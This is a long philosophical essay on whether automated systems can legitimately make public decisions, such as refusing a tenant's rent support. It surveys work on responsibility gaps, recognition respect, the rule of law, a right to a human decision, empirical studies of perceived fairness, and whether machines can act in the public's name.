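Philosophers first discussed answerability for machines as a problem about blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine's decision causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can foresee and control what it does. For example, a manufacturer is responsible for faulty brakes, and a driver is responsible for ignoring the warning light. Matthias argued that this condition is not met when machines learn from experience, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what the machine will do.

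Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagining an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and the commander did not choose this one. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. A benefits agency could face a milder version of the problem if its machine mistook a loan for savings and refused a valid claim, and the claimant lost their flat as a result.

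A legislature can close much of the gap by deciding in advance who pays for a machine's mistakes. Employers already owe compensation for many of their employees' mistakes, even when they did nothing wrong themselves, and a statute could make an agency liable for its machine on the same terms. People are also responsible for their own choices about the machine, which narrows the gap further. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, points to many such choices, including what data to train it on, how to interpret its outputs and whether to use it at all. An official who installs a machine knowing that it will make some unpredictable errors is responsible for taking that risk.

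However, liability can fall on the wrong person. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise automated systems may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control. A caseworker who signs four hundred recommendations a day is in roughly this position. It would hardly be fair to make that caseworker liable, even though it would give the claimant somebody to sue.

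These arguments all concern mistakes, but the decision to refuse the tenant was correct, so there is no error to blame on anyone or compensate for. Anyone who thinks the machine still wronged the tenant needs another argument.

### The moral weight of a correct decision

Susienka starts from recognition respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished in 1977 from esteem for someone's merits. Recognition respect means treating someone as a person whose standing limits what may be done to them, and a dishonest claimant deserves as much of it as an honest one. Susienka argues that when a decision could change someone's life, recognition respect requires a moral agent to endorse the decision for that particular person, aware of what it will mean for them. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Her examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment.

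On this view, an official who only reports a machine's output does not bear the weight of the decision. The machine cannot bear it either, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and is not vulnerable as humans are. Susienka rejects the objection that a machine treats people as equals if it applies the same rules to everyone, because it would do so without recognising any of them.

"Bearing the weight" could mean feeling it, and Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about someone else "ought not leave us cold". It could also mean taking responsibility, with the official adopting the decision as their own and being prepared to defend it to the person affected. A judge with thirty cases to hear may feel nothing about the nineteenth and still take responsibility for the sentence, while another agonises and then blames the guidelines. The tenant has a better claim to an official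 who takes responsibility than to one who feels bad, because nobody can feel something on demand and the tenant would usually have no way of knowing what the official felt.

Susienka also objects that machines judge people by statistics about others, such as those who share their postcode. This is a fair complaint about a program that predicts reoffending, but it applies less well to the tenant, whose own bank statements settled the claim. Even so, the machine learned what "available" means from other people's cases.

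She anticipates the objection that she merely assumes machines are not moral agents. She replies that today's systems pursue goals but show no sign of becoming capable of self-reflection or recognition. She adds that even if a machine could bear moral weight, people might be wrong to hand the task to something that lacks the obligations human beings have to one another. This second argument would also count against using a machine with a conscience, so it supports a requirement that human beings decide. That requirement is stricter than requiring a moral agent and needs its own defence.

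Susienka also worries about the people who hand decisions over. She draws on John Dewey, who thought that democracies break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Having to impose a rule on a real person reminds officials to ask whether the rule is a good one, and she fears that officials and citizens who stop making hard decisions will lose both the habit and the ability. Her prediction about what widespread automation would do to a society may be right, but it doesn't give the tenant grounds to complain about a single letter.

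### Respect for people who can reason

John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, has developed the most detailed argument of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he contrasts diagnosing cancer with sentencing an offender. A patient mainly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a machine makes it. But an offender sentenced by a robot seems to lose something, even if the sentence is less biased than a judge's would have been. He tries to explain what the offender loses in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*.

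1. The rule of law requires officials to decide cases in line with the rules that the state has announced.
2. The main purpose of this requirement is to respect people's rational autonomy.
3. A decision-maker that lacks rational autonomy cannot fully respect it in others.
4. Machines lack rational autonomy.
5. So a machine's decisions fall short of the rule of law, even when they match the rules.

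Tasioulas deliberately starts from a modest account of the rule of law. He takes it from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who listed eight formal requirements, including that laws be public, clear, stable and not retroactive, and that decisions match the rules. Tasioulas thinks this account gives machine judges their best chance, because their defenders usually praise their consistency. A richer account that included democracy or human rights would be harder for machines to satisfy.

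Rational autonomy is the capacity to step back from one's desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the result. Governing by clear and stable rules respects this capacity because people can plan with the rules in mind. A tenant who knew how the agency treated savings might have bought the wheelchair before applying. If officials then ignored the rules, that planning would have been useless.

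So far, a machine that applies the rules correctly seems to respect the tenant's autonomy, so the argument depends on the third step. To support it, Tasioulas describes three things people can get from a human judge: an explanation, someone to answer for the decision, and a kind of reciprocity. He introduces them with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors rush between patients, prescribing by trial and error and explaining nothing, while free doctors question their patients, learn from them and prescribe nothing until they have persuaded them to agree. Tasioulas compares a machine trained on past cases to the slave doctor.

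**Explanation.** A person who knows the reasons for a decision can check it against the law and challenge it. Tasioulas doubts, for four reasons, that a learning system can provide such reasons. There may be no explanation available, because the owner keeps the system secret or even its designers do not understand it. An explanation may be too technical for the person affected. Or, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi also objects, it may consist of a mere correlation (one program told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture) or of legal reasons that played no part in the decision.

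These are serious worries about many systems, but they do not support the moral-agency requirement. Tasioulas accepts that older "expert systems", which follow rules stated in ordinary language, might overcome them. A simple program that compared the tenant's balance with the legal limit could report exactly why it refused the claim, even though it had no conscience. The demand for explanations concerns how agencies design and choose their machines.

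Tasioulas says that a human judge makes three commitments: to the law as a source of reasons, to deciding cases according to it, and to a particular ruling as what the law requires. Judges can take responsibility for their rulings because they could have declined to make these commitments. A machine cannot consider whether to commit itself to the legal system, so in Tasioulas's view it cannot be answerable, however good its explanations are. He thinks people value an answerable judge even when they vehemently disagree with the ruling, which is partly why some litigants want a judge to hear their case even when they expect to lose.

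Tasioulas considers the reply that the designers and officials behind the machine can answer for it. He agrees that they are responsible, but says that answering for a system is different from answering for a decision. The head of the agency can explain to claimants in general why it uses the machine, but only someone who has considered the tenant's file can tell the tenant "I refused your claim" and give their reasons.

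**Reciprocity.** When officials commit to applying the rules and citizens use the same rules to guide their conduct, each side recognises the other as able to reason. Tasioulas sees this most clearly in a trial, where the parties present arguments and the judge shows in the ruling that he or she has considered them. A machine could process the tenant's arguments and change its output in response, but on Tasioulas's view it would still not be reasoning alongside the tenant, because it is not guided by the law as the tenant is.

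The third step is most plausible if respect is an attitude, because something without attitudes cannot respect anybody. But "not respecting" the tenant could mean either treating the tenant with disrespect or merely lacking that attitude. A cash machine has no respect for its users but does not insult them. Tasioulas would probably say that the officials insulted the tenant by leaving the tenant to a machine. Whether their decision was disrespectful may then depend on why they made it and what they offered the tenant instead.

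Tasioulas says that we must weigh what the litigant loses against faster and more accurate decisions, one area of law at a time. He does not claim to have shown that machine judges are always wrong. He understands the rule of law as an ideal that legal systems can satisfy to different degrees. His argument therefore supports the weaker reading of the moral-agency requirement, on which a human decision-maker is valuable but other considerations can matter more.

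### A right to a human decision

Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, propose a new human right to a human decision, covering some of the choices that significantly affect people's rights, duties or basic interests. Their examples include prison sentences, university admissions and eligibility for welfare benefits. They argue that machines should never make some of these decisions, and may make others only if the people affected can opt out in advance or appeal to a human afterwards. They leave it to democratic publics to sort decisions into these groups, and expect the answers to vary between cultures. European Union data protection law already contains a limited version of the right.

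The difference between opting out and appealing would matter a good deal to the tenant. Under an opt-out, the tenant can ask for a caseworker to consider the claim from the start. Under a right of appeal, the refusal stands until the tenant challenges it, and the tenant may be in arrears by the time anyone reads the file. Claimants who are ill, frightened of officials or unable to follow the letter are the least likely to appeal. In an earlier interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas said he understood the right primarily as a right to have a human make the decision, rather than to appeal against a machine's.

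Both options also let people accept the machine. If a claimant may validly choose a machine's decision, authority over that claimant does not strictly require a moral agent. A human decision would be a right people can insist on or waive, like a jury trial in countries where defendants may waive it. Only the proposal's outright ban fits the strict reading of the moral-agency requirement, and Ober and Tasioulas say they have not made a case for excluding machine judges entirely.

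They also imagine that engineers built a conscious machine with rational autonomy. They regard this as far-fetched, but think such a machine would still lack what they call solidarity. A human judge who shows mercy to an offender with an abusive childhood can think, "I might have turned out the same way." A machine could pass the same sentence, but in their view it would mean something different, because the machine does not share the human condition. Like Susienka's point about obligations, this is a reason to want a human judge even if machines became moral agents.

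### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) similarly argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day stand trial for theft before other jurors. This possibility gives the juror a reason to take care and makes the verdict part of a system in which citizens rule themselves. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once it also has robot defendants.

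Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that being able to imagine oneself on trial makes mercy possible. They conclude that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle, and that people should keep making some decisions even if machines become better at them in every measurable way.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal matters because of what it achieves, and that a legal system with machine judges might achieve the same ends by other means. For example, human judges might become careless or oppressive if they were above the law, so making them subject to it restrains them. A machine has no privileges to protect, and an agency could test it for carelessness. If this is right, machines do not need to be exposed to judgment in the way that human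 judges do.

The reply works well if role reversal is a safeguard, but less well if, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also hold, role reversal is part of what makes a verdict an act of self-rule, since testing a machine does not make it a fellow citizen. But that version of the idea is demanding. A well-paid official could in theory become poor and claim help with the rent, though many never will, and a male judge cannot become a pregnant defendant. Many human judges fail the test if it requires a real possibility of changing places, but if a remote possibility is enough, role reversal does little to make judges careful or merciful.

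The role-reversal test is also separate from moral agency. A king whom no court can try fails it even if he has an excellent conscience. A machine might pass it without understanding right and wrong, if the law could somehow punish the machine and it had something to lose.

### Judges as people who give reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons (2026) argue that technology cannot take away the dignity people have as human beings, although it can lead others to disregard it. The dignity of an office, however, can decline, because it depends on how its holders act and whether the public respects them. People respect judges largely for their ability to reason and explain their decisions, so Tamez and Symons think judges who rely on systems they do not understand may lose that respect, even if those judges formally make the final decision.

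Tamez and Symons acknowledge that courts already tolerate a good deal of secrecy. Judges do not have to give reasons for every ruling, and juries deliberate in private, which protects jurors from pressure and bribery. They think these cases are different because the procedures are trustworthy and we can trace responsibility to an individual. The second reason is hard to apply to a jury, because its members reach a verdict together and in secret, and the defendant has nobody to question afterwards.

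A jury in an ordinary American or English criminal trial neither explains its verdict nor answers for it, yet few people think that its verdicts lack authority for that reason. This makes juries an awkward case for anyone who thinks that legitimate authority always requires a decision-maker who does both. Defenders of answerability could say that the judge and the appeal courts answer for the trial as a whole. They could also rely on reciprocity, as Tasioulas does when he describes juries as a way for ordinary citizens to take part in judging their fellows. On either view, a person can be bound by a decision for which no individual gives reasons. If it is enough that someone answers for the trial as a whole, a defender of machines will ask why it is not enough for an agency as a whole to answer for a machine's decisions.

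### Officials nobody meets

Officials make most decisions in public administration without anything resembling a trial. A caseworker who never meets the tenant reads a file for ten minutes, picks a standard paragraph and sends a letter with a printed signature. The caseworker may not even be paying full attention. If recognition respect requires someone to confront what a refusal will do to this particular tenant, agencies routinely fail to show it, and did so long before they had computers.

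Tasioulas discusses a general form of this objection, which is that he compares machines as they are with judges as they ought to be. He replies that human judges at least *could* live up to the ideal, which gives people something to hope for. This hope is worth something if the tenant can act on it. If a caseworker has refused a claim without thinking, the tenant can ring up, complain or appeal to make them think about it. If the agency does not answer the phone, it is little comfort that its staff could have reflected on the claim.

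This suggests that people can reasonably demand access to someone who will answer to them, which an agency could provide while still using a machine. Suppose the refusal letter names an official with the time and power to reopen the file. If the tenant calls, the official reads the claim herself, listens to the argument about the wheelchair, and either pays or explains why she too would refuse. She is then answering for a decision about this tenant, not only for the system. Even though a machine made the original decision, the tenant would be better placed than someone whose claim an unreachable caseworker refused.

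Susienka would object that people with the power to overrule a machine rarely do so. That is a good reason to give the official time and to check how often she changes the result. Susienka would also object that nobody bore the weight of the decision until the tenant complained. This is true, but it is equally true of many refusals by human beings. Critics who consider those refusals illegitimate too can keep the principle, but they would then have to condemn much of the modern state.

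Some people may also prefer not to deal with a person. A disabled claimant who has met with contempt at the benefits office might be relieved to have a machine read the file. Susienka says she does not want to deny AI judges to people who want them, and she mentions people whom officials have repeatedly treated with bias. She cites a 2021 poll in which about half of Europeans favoured replacing some of their legislators with AI. She takes this as a sign that trust between people has broken down and thinks governments should try to repair it. That may be good advice, but the repair may come too late for a claimant who needs a decision this month.

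### What people regard as fair

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reported nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants generally did not want machines to make moral decisions, even when the outcome was good. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Participants were more accepting of machines that only gave advice.

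*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on what people think machine judges lack. Americans read about a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a criminal sentence. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the person affected had a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. But a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, and a machine that held a hearing or gave an understandable decision could be rated as fair as a human judge who did not.

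Doubts about whether the machine was accurate and thorough explained the gap better than doubts about whether it understood the litigant or gave the litigant a voice. One would expect the opposite if people mainly wanted someone to answer to them. The result suggests many people would accept machine judges once they had seen good evidence of accuracy. The analysis was exploratory, however, and people are not always good at identifying why something strikes them as unfair.

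The participants were also judging other people's cases. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know the judge might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Her report is informal, but it describes the views of people who have been sentenced themselves.

Later experiments added a human reviewer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief, according to a seminar notice in the Dutch law journal NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Adding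 a human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly in some other groups. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but rated a human judge working with AI much like a human judge alone.

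These results count against using public opinion as a test of answerability. Most participants were satisfied when a judge glanced at the machine's recommendation and approved it, though such a judge has not considered the litigant's situation and would struggle to give reasons of their own. An agency could therefore look fair to the public by hiring people to sign the machine's letters without reading the files.

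People do not always favour human decision-makers. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a person, and concern about human bias did not explain the choice. The same participants nevertheless viewed decisions more favourably when a person had made them, although their ratings depended mainly on their own financial interests and their ideas of fairness. The decision-maker people choose therefore does not always predict whose decisions they will rate more favourably. The setting also differs from a courtroom, since dividing money may seem to require arithmetic more than mercy.

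### Seeming fair and being legitimate

All these experiments measure *perceived* fairness, which governments have good reason to care about. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and *Fair governance with humans and machines* links the same perceptions to whether people see a government's actions as legitimate. A benefits agency that everyone considers unfair will face more appeals and more evasion, however good its system is.

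But if Susienka is right, a machine's refusal denies the tenant respect even if the tenant is content with it. If she is wrong, widespread dislike of machine judges would still not show that they lack the right to decide, just as popular prejudice against women judges would not have shown that women lacked it. The experiments therefore cannot settle what people are owed, though they can correct claims about what people want.

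Public attitudes might bear on the question directly, because what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Dismissing an employee by text message is insulting largely because people understand it that way, and if everyone came to prefer text messages, it might stop being an insult. Similarly, tenants who had grown up with machine refusals might see no more disrespect in them than in a parking ticket from a camera. Susienka would regard this as a further loss, since people would no longer notice that nobody had considered them. Whether she is right depends on whether being considered by another person is valuable in itself or only because of what it currently expresses.

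## Whether a machine can act in the public's name

A letter refusing a tenant rent support has the agency's name at the top because the refusal is supposed to come from the state. If a neighbour who knew benefits law had read the tenant's bank statements and reached the same conclusion, the tenant could have ignored it. According to the third argument for the moral-agency requirement, a machine is in much the same position as the neighbour. It may apply the rules correctly, but it cannot act in the citizens' name, so its refusal is not really a public decision.

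Having someone who can answer to the tenant would not be enough to meet this objection, because a private company that processed claims might answer every question and still have no standing to speak for the public. The argument's defenders first developed it against private companies and later applied it to machines.

### Acting for people and acting in their name

In *Reclaiming the Public*, the legal theorists Dorfman and Harel (2024) distinguish institutions that act *for* people from institutions that act *in their name*. A lifeguard who forbids a swimmer to dive into shallow water acts for the swimmer, but nobody would say that the swimmer gave the order. Dorfman and Harel think political authority has to be exercised in people's name. When a legislature imposes a tax, citizens should be able to regard the tax as their own doing, even if they dislike paying it.

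Dorfman and Harel's main example comes from the Book of Exodus. Moses reads God's laws to the Israelites, who promise to obey, and on the traditional interpretation they promise before they know what the laws are. *A Public Conception of Political Authority*, the book's first chapter, supposes that the laws are just, that the consent is real and that everyone had an equal say in giving it. It still calls the arrangement tyrannical, because the laws were made for the Israelites and do not express their own outlook. The example has a parallel in a wise machine that citizens had voted to obey. Many readers will find "tyrannical" too strong for just laws that a people freely accepted, but anyone who objects to the machine probably shares some of Dorfman and Harel's unease about Moses.

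On their account, a decision is in the citizens' name if it meets two conditions. *Perspectivism* requires the decision to reflect the citizens' perspective, or at least to be consistent with it. *Attributability* requires that citizens can be held responsible for the decision. Neither condition requires officials to follow opinion polls. Citizens can be wrong about what their own values imply, so a faithful official may decide a case differently from how they would. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee legitimacy, since the authority must also be minimally just, its subjects' values must not diverge radically, and it must be possible to represent them effectively.

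Dorfman and Harel contrast this view with two common defences of public institutions, that they are more efficient than private ones and that they are more loyal to the general interest. Both defences depend on comparing performance, and a company or an AI system might perform better. Moor, who takes an instrumental view, would accept that result. Dorfman and Harel think the comparison leaves out a kind of freedom. In their view, people who choose their own jobs and friends are still not fully free if others make their community's laws for them.

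### From private prisons to machines

In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law that would have allowed a private company to run a prison. Dorfman and Harel (2012), in *The Case Against Privatization*, argue that a private guard can conform to the state's orders but cannot execute them, because the guard's acts do not count as the state's. This matters for punishment because they think its purpose is to condemn a crime on behalf of the political community, which a company's employee does not do by locking a cell door. Their argument does not assume that private prisons treat inmates worse.

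A public employee can do what a private one cannot, even when both follow the same rulebook, because of how a public official is supposed to decide cases the rules don't settle. The official sets aside personal opinions about what would be best, works out what the public's view implies for the case, and stays open to correction by elected politicians throughout. Dorfman and Harel think officials can do this because they belong to a shared practice in which politicians and civil servants continually guide one another. A contractor works outside that practice, so an inmate subject to the contractor's discretion is subject to a private person's judgement.

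*Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), a later chapter of *Reclaiming the Public*, extends this reasoning to machines. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. The value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on whether they are good decisions.
2. Public decisions are like this, because their legitimacy depends on officials making them in the citizens' name.
3. A decision is in the citizens' name only if it is transparent, open to their participation and open to challenge.
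4. Decisions by AI systems often fail these conditions, for structural reasons that will not pass as the technology improves.
5. So decisions by AI systems do not count as public, and using such systems extensively weakens citizens' authorship of what the state does.

This conclusion is narrower than the claim that no machine may ever exercise public authority. The book as a whole treats using AI as impermissible for certain policies and decisions, so it may be permissible for others.

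The third step doesn't specify whether each decision must be open to citizens or only the general arrangements. If each decision must be, human caseworkers fail too, because no citizen takes part when a caseworker refuses a claim. If only the general arrangements must be, an agency could publish the savings rule and the machine's test results, consult the public before installing the machine, and hear appeals afterwards. Citizens would then have as much part in the tenant's refusal as they have in most refusals now. To show that the failure is structural, Dorfman and Harel must explain why a machine used under such arrangements would still not be acting for the public.

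Perspectivism does not obviously explain why a public decision-maker needs a conscience. In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), a computer called Multivac questions a single voter and calculates from the answers and a mass of other data how the whole country would have voted. Multivac could reflect the citizens' perspective more accurately than a real election with a low turnout. If representing people consists in matching their outlook, Multivac represents them very well. Yet it seems wrong that all the citizens but one have done nothing. The conditions of participation and challenge explain this, but Multivac would fail them even if it had a conscience, because they concern what citizens do rather than what kind of being should process a claim.

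### Whether deferring to the public takes a conscience

A better candidate for the missing reason is that machines cannot defer to the public's decisions. On this view, the tenant's caseworker refuses the claim because the public has decided through its laws how far to help people with savings, and the caseworker treats that decision as a reason. A machine produces the same refusal without treating anything as a reason.

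Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher who also opposes privatisation, argues that someone acts in your name if you have validly authorised them, they act intentionally, they act for reasons your authorisation does not exclude, and they keep within a reasonable interpretation of the task you gave them. Private companies tend to fail the condition about reasons because they have aims of their own, such as profit. The tenant's machine has no shareholders or career to protect, so it seems less likely than a company to act for an excluded reason, although the firm that built it may have influenced its behaviour. If the machine fails Cordelli's test, it is because it does not act intentionally or for reasons at all.

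This returns to the dispute about acting for the right reasons, where Purves and colleagues would say that the machine has no reasons at all. Even if they are right, the argument supports only the claim that deference requires an agent that can adopt someone else's purposes. That is slightly different from the moral-agency requirement, because it is not obvious that such an agent must have a conscience. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that good civil servants carry out orders they disagree with as conscientiously as if they agreed. An official with no moral convictions, who simply took pride in following the public's instructions, could do this well.

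Dorfman and Harel could reply that the public's purposes are partly moral. To decide whether the public would want a disabled person to live on their wheelchair fund, an official has to understand ideas such as need and fairness as the public understands them. This is a good reply to the suggestion that a wholly amoral official could do the job. But it makes the argument depend on whether machines can understand those ideas, so the need to act in the public's name is no longer a separate reason to exclude machines.

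### Discretion and control

Critics of the argument about prisons have questioned whether public employees speak for the public any better than private ones. Suppose a man betrays his friend, and she writes him an angry letter and pays a stranger to read it aloud to him. The reproach is still hers. If she instead pays a company to send someone who shouts a standard script she has never read, he could fairly say that the company is reproaching him. The critics think the difference is control, since in the first case she decided what he would hear.

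Prison staff always have some discretion over matters such as searches and living conditions, so a private warden can never merely carry out the state's instructions. But public wardens have discretion too. If the staff of public prisons developed strong professional norms that most citizens would reject, and politicians did not intervene, it is hard to see why those prisons would act in the public's name more than a private prison whose managers followed the public's wishes closely.

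Dorfman and Harel answer that politicians *could* intervene in a public prison at any time, and that this possibility is what matters. The critics respond that a government could regulate private prisons so that they were equally open to intervention. They also distinguish being responsible for an act from having someone perform it in your name. A minister who could have stopped a bad practice is responsible for it, but the inmates may still have been subject to the wardens' choices rather than the public's.

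If control is what matters, some machines meet the requirement rather well. A minister who wants to change how an agency treats savings can have a programmer alter one line of a rule-based program, and every claim will follow the new policy the next morning. Thousands of caseworkers would need guidance and training to make the same change, and some would quietly carry on as before. The tenant's machine, however, is more like the company with the unread script. If nobody at the agency ever examined what it counts as "available", nobody with authority decided that money for a wheelchair should be included.

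John Gardner, an Oxford legal philosopher, criticised the argument about prisons on different grounds. In remarks quoted in a review on the legal website Jotwell, he accepted that privatisation was dangerous but doubted that it helped to look for tasks that only the state could ever perform. He feared that a country might hand over its prisons, trains and tax offices one at a time, each to a competent company, and find that together these changes had replaced oversight by voters with oversight by the rich. Dorfman and Harel (2015) similarly warn in *Against Privatization as Such* that privatisation replaces shared responsibility and political engagement with fragmentation.

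Gardner's concern applies easily to machines and may be the most persuasive part of the case against them. Citizens who never serve as officials, meet officials or hear them argue about a rule may stop thinking of the state's decisions as their own. But this is a prediction about the effects of widespread automation, so it needs evidence. It also gives the tenant little reason to say that this particular refusal lacked authority.

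Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes more concretely what an agency might lose. She argues that public administrations track the public's varied and conflicting view of its own interests through constant interaction among officials and between officials and elected politicians. Much of what officials know is tacit. A caseworker might mention over lunch that the savings rule keeps catching people who need equipment, a colleague might have seen the same thing, and their manager might raise it with the minister's office. Frost thinks machine learning is largely incompatible with this kind of knowledge and exchange, and would remain so even if engineers eliminated bias and opacity. She concludes that algorithmic decisions have an *impoverished* publicness, a description that allows for degrees. An agency that automated routine claims but kept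 experienced staff talking to claimants and one another would presumably lose less than one that dismissed them.

### Publicity as a test

A rival view focuses less on who decides and more on what citizens can check. It relies on the principle of publicity, which requires public decisions to be based on reasons that those affected can find out and assess. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a version of this principle. He thinks that because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to favour their own interests, a state must treat its citizens as equals in a way they can see.

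Democratic theorists who apply this idea to machine learning arrive at three conditions for legitimate administrative and judicial decisions:

1. The decision serves the ends that the democratic lawmaker has chosen.
2. It rests on reasons that align it with those ends.
3. The people subject to the decision have access to those reasons.

These theorists doubt that decisions by machine learning satisfy the conditions. But the conditions do not explicitly require a conscience, so a machine without one might be able to meet them.

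Serving the lawmaker's ends is the easiest part of acting in the public's name for a machine. If the legislature wants to help people who cannot pay their rent and to refuse those who can, a machine that makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers serves those ends better.

The condition about reasons rules out some methods even when they give correct results. A judge who convicts a guilty defendant on the toss of a coin has not decided for a reason. Police who fined the owner of a sports car because such cars are often driven too fast would have the wrong kind of reason, because it does not concern how fast this driver was going. Like Susienka's complaint about statistics, this objection mostly does not apply to the tenant's refusal, which is most open to it at the step that classifies the wheelchair money as available.

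Whether that step "rests on reasons" depends on what the phrase means. It might mean that the reason moved the decision-maker, in which case Purves and colleagues' doubts about machines apply again. Or it might mean that the law and the facts determined the outcome, so that a different rule or a smaller balance would have produced a different letter. The purpose of publicity favours this second, less demanding reading. Citizens can check whether the stated rule and facts support the decision and whether similar cases come out the same way. They cannot inspect a caseworker's motives, and the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment left the influence of sympathy out of their written reasons.

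Current systems most often fail on access, partly because of the secrecy and poor understanding that Tasioulas describes. A neural network spreads its information across a vast number of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. Its errors can be strange, as when changing a few pixels makes a program misidentify a picture. These obstacles make one another worse, since an outside expert who might have made sense of a puzzling error may have no right to examine the program.

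An agency can avoid many of these obstacles by refusing to buy secret software and by using a rule-based program for the parts of a claim that need only arithmetic. A machine without a conscience could then meet all three conditions, while a conscientious caseworker who decides on instinct and records nothing would fail the third. So publicity gives the tenant a strong complaint against an opaque machine, but it does not support the moral-agency requirement.

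The theorists who set out the conditions also allow for some opacity. Many steps in public administration never came with reasons, as when a police officer checks a driver's face against a licence, so little is lost if a camera does this instead. For other steps, they would allow a government to use machine learning if it decides to do so publicly and for stated reasons, and if the bodies that hear appeals do not rely on automation. This compromise is practical, but a tenant who receives an unexplained refusal would know why the agency uses a machine without knowing why their own claim failed, and would have to appeal to find out.

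### Explanations for the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Lazar extends the same principle beyond the person affected to the whole political community. He argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of that community can determine that officials are exercising it properly, so officials owe the community an explanation too. This covers cases where the affected person has no wish to complain. If the machine wrongly approved thousands of claims, the successful claimants would be unlikely to ask why, but taxpayers and journalists would still need to know.

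An explanation for the community need not describe the system's inner workings. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), drawing on Lazar, write in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that it should, among other things, identify what caused the outcome and which human choices contributed to it, and should still hold when details of the case change slightly. Investigators could test the tenant's machine by submitting the same claim with different balances and different reasons for saving. If the machine refused a claimant who was saving for a wheelchair and paid one who was saving for a car, the public would learn something important about it without anyone reading its weights.

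Lazar's duty falls on the people who hold power, which makes it easier to satisfy than Tasioulas's demand for a judge who can explain a personal commitment to the ruling. An agency, as an organisation, can explain its machine's decisions even though the machine has no view of its own. But the explanation has to be true, and the agency must have tested the machine enough to give one.

### The people behind the machine

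The argument so far has treated the machine as exercising authority, but one could reply that the authority belongs to the people who authorise the machine. People don't worry about whether a speed camera can act for the public when it produces a fine, because the legislature set the limit, the police installed the camera, and they are responsible for the fine. If the agency is responsible for refusing the tenant in the same way, it does not matter that the machine has no conscience, because the officials who run the agency presumably do.

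Schmitz and Bryson develop this reply for government offices. They accept that modern AI is more than a simple tool, since it is general-purpose, partly autonomous and built into many processes at once. But they deny that machines can be moral agents in the sense a bureaucracy needs. Officials keep to their duties partly because they care about promotion, reputation and staying out of prison. An engineer can design a system to respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove that response or delete the memory of the penalty. Schmitz and Bryson therefore compare AI to muscles and sinews, which increase what an organisation can do while people decide its direction.

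Schmitz and Bryson want to avoid what they call an *ethics sink*, a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have mistaken something for a moral agent. Suppose the tenant asks who refused the claim and a member of staff replies that "the system decided". If everyone in the office comes to think of the system as a colleague who made the choice, nobody will look for the person who should answer for it. Schmitz and Bryson blame such outcomes on the design of the system and the office, deny that AI makes them inevitable, and propose three rules for avoiding them.

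Agencies should keep clear and just lines of accountability, so that every decision involving AI leads back to people who answer, directly or through their superiors, to elected politicians. These people must have something to lose, but they must also have real discretion. Without it, they would be the kind of "moral crumple zone" that Yeung warned about.

People must be able to verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate, but they need not understand how it works. For example, if a program lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read the documents and check whether the list is right.

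A bureaucracy has two purposes, to implement the legislature's decisions faithfully and to keep the state stable and capable over the long term, which is called stewardship. Agencies should introduce AI only where it damages neither. Schmitz and Bryson cite the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that stewardship depends on officials having different moral dispositions. A strict caseworker and a lenient one correct each other, and one of them may refuse an improper order or report it. An office that uses one system to decide all its claims could lose this variety, and a new government with bad intentions would meet less resistance.

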